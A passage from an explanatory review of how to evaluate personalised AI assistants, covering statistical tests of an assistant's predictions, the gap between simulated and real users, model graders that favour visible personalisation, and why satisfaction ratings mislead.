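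She can learn more from each choice by testing the assistant and the generic judge on the same questions, because only the questions where their predictions differ show which one predicts better. If the assistant gets 70 questions right and the generic judge gets 62, they might differ on 20 questions, with the assistant right on 14 and the generic judge on six. If each were equally likely to be right on those 20, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the assistant's lead could be luck.

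If her time is short, she could have both of them predict several hundred possible choices, then answer only 50 on which they differ. The assistant would have a less than 1% chance of getting at least 35 of those right by luck. If it got 35 right, though, that 70% wouldn't describe its accuracy on her other choices.

The last step of the test is much less precise. With ten choices per change, a score of seven has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so she will detect only a clear success or a clear failure.

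### Simulated users are too easy to please

Few researchers test personalisation on the people it is meant for. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Only two included studies with real end users, and 18 used synthetic users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured what changes when a language model stands in for a human user. The study used 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, in which a language model normally plays the customer. It had 451 people play the customer with the same assistant and compared them with 31 simulators on an index of behaviour, task success and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was measured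 against another.

The simulators gave their details all at once, showed little real uncertainty and tried something else when the assistant made a mistake, without pointing it out. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated it too generously, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. In a test of outdated preferences, a simulator this cooperative might work around the assistant's wrong assumption without exposing it. The human participants were also playing a role, so users with problems of their own may differ from simulators even more.

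A simulator can also object as often as people do overall, but at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared real users' messages in WildChat with simulated ones written from the same point in the conversation, to see whether users object more when the assistant challenges a view they have stated. The main GPT simulator reacted to such challenges far less than people did and tended to repeat its request. It also corrected the view it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

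*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real and simulated users across 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and narrowed it by combining simulators that behave differently. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained on it works with real people. Developers who can't recruit people can at least test their assistant on a simulator that wasn't used to train it. In that paper, such a test reproduced the weakness found in the user study.

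*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is one of two large benchmarks that use human material but don't measure what a particular user prefers. It starts from 2,500 real WildChat conversations, but GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and simulated the later conversations in which a user's information changes. Annotators who weren't the users checked the results. *AlpsBench* shows that real conversations are more varied than synthetic ones, but it doesn't compare models' scores on the two, so we can't tell from it how much synthetic tests overstate performance.

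In the real conversations, people sometimes play a character, which tidier invented histories may miss. If an adult once role-played as a student, an assistant shouldn't put the student's details in the adult's CV. GPT-4.1 mini kept the user and the character separate in 26% of cases without a memory system, and in only 14% to 22% with one.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,298 pairs of replies for 200 constructed personas. Nine annotators chose the better reply for each persona, and the majority's choice counted as correct. The best models scored about 80%, and 70% on the hardest pairs. These scores measure how well a model agrees with strangers about what a described character would like. Models that retrieved passages from a persona's history did about as well as models with no personal information. Many benchmarks don't test models without personal information.

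Zhang and colleagues found that models extract less reliable attributes from real conversations than from simulated ones, which is still the clearest evidence on personalisation itself.

### Model graders favour visible personalisation

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote one reply in each pair with the person's memories and the other without them. Under an ordinary instruction to use relevant memories, people preferred the reply with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instruction encouraged as much personalisation as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

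GPT-5.2 then judged the pairs on which users had strong preferences. It agreed with them 58.1% of the time, while always choosing the reply without memories would have scored 55.0%. GPT-5.2 favoured the reply with memories in 67.2% of pairs, while users favoured it in 45.0%. A developer who relied on this grader would conclude that memory improved the replies, although users slightly preferred the replies without memories. The researchers had selected the pairs in which memory made the most difference, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary replies.

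A grader trained on the users' choices reached the 72.8% mentioned above, but a version that used only length, format and general quality scored 67.0%. Most of the full grader's score therefore didn't depend on judging how the reply used the person's memories.

Balepur and colleagues saw a similar gap with a research assistant that suggests how to tailor a report. Model judges using simulated profiles chose its personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. Five researchers who tried an early version liked both kinds about equally. In later interviews, 21 researchers were satisfied with 73% of the system's output. The rest contained nine common faults that the automatic tests missed, such as applying a claim from one paper to all of a person's work. None of four model judges predicted the researchers' dissatisfaction better than a baseline that always gave the more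 common answer.

Some graders seem to score replies higher just because the personalisation is visible. Zhang and colleagues found that several open models gave higher marks to replies with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while human annotators were indifferent to such phrases. The best model judge's scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at only about 0.37. But the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at just 0.33, so part of the problem is that strangers disagree about what suits someone.

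For the same reason, a grader's agreement with outside annotators is limited evidence that it can stand in for the user. The judge in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) matched the majority of its annotators 90% of the time, but those annotators were computer science graduate students judging on other people's behalf. Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people and models judged replies to personalised prompts from another user's point of view. Models agreed with one another 91.7% of the time, but people agreed with one another only 58.0% of the time and with models 58.9%.

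The chief executive should therefore grade the replies herself where she can. If she needs a model to grade a larger number, she should check its grades against a sample of her own and run it more than once on the same replies. The two small judge models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reversed about 14% of their verdicts when they were given the same replies again.

### Multiple choice and hard questions

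Dey and colleagues compared free responses with multiple choice and found that models can often pick out a suitable reply that they wouldn't have written. Multiple choice helps researchers diagnose errors because they can include an old preference among the options, as HorizonBench does, but the options also give the model hints that a real request lacks.

The chief executive's test has the same weakness, because a model that predicts her choices may still give her poor advice. She can add 20 real requests to the test and have the model answer each one twice, once with her record and once without. She then picks the better reply without knowing which one used her record.

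Like HorizonBench, many benchmarks select their questions in ways that change the scores. To make AlpsBench harder, Xiao and colleagues kept only users who had revealed something indirectly. Tao and colleagues removed the pairs their annotators disagreed on most, though personal taste may matter most in those pairs. Such scores can rank models on the chosen questions, but they don't show how often an assistant would get an ordinary request right. Likewise, the chief executive's 100 choices all involve a conflict, so her assistant will probably do better on an ordinary day than on the test.

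### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Asking the user whether she is happy with the assistant would be easier, but her answer may depend on what she expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models to recreate an image, write to a potential employer and invent funny acronyms. Everyone first read a page about the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a more capable model for another third, and described a less capable one for the rest.

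The quality of people's work depended on the model's actual capability, and the description had no clear effect on it. The description did affect how useful and intelligent people thought the model was, and this effect shrank but did not disappear after they used the model. Changes in their ratings were strongly related to whether the model had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales), but not clearly related to the quality of their work (−0.01 and 0.11).

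These coefficients probably exaggerate the contrast. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Scores that noisy would hide part of any real relationship with quality. Whether a model met someone's expectations is also an opinion, so it would tend to correlate with their other opinions of the model. The effect of the descriptions is stronger evidence, because Morabito and colleagues randomly assigned the descriptions. But the experiment lasted only one session, and months of use might correct a false first impression.

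If an assistant tells the chief executive that it has learned what matters to her, that could change her ratings in the same way, whether or not its record is right. She also can't mark a reply down for leaving out a warning if she doesn't know it's missing, as with the one about carbon monoxide. If she uses ratings, she should rate replies without knowing which ones drew on the assistant's record of her.
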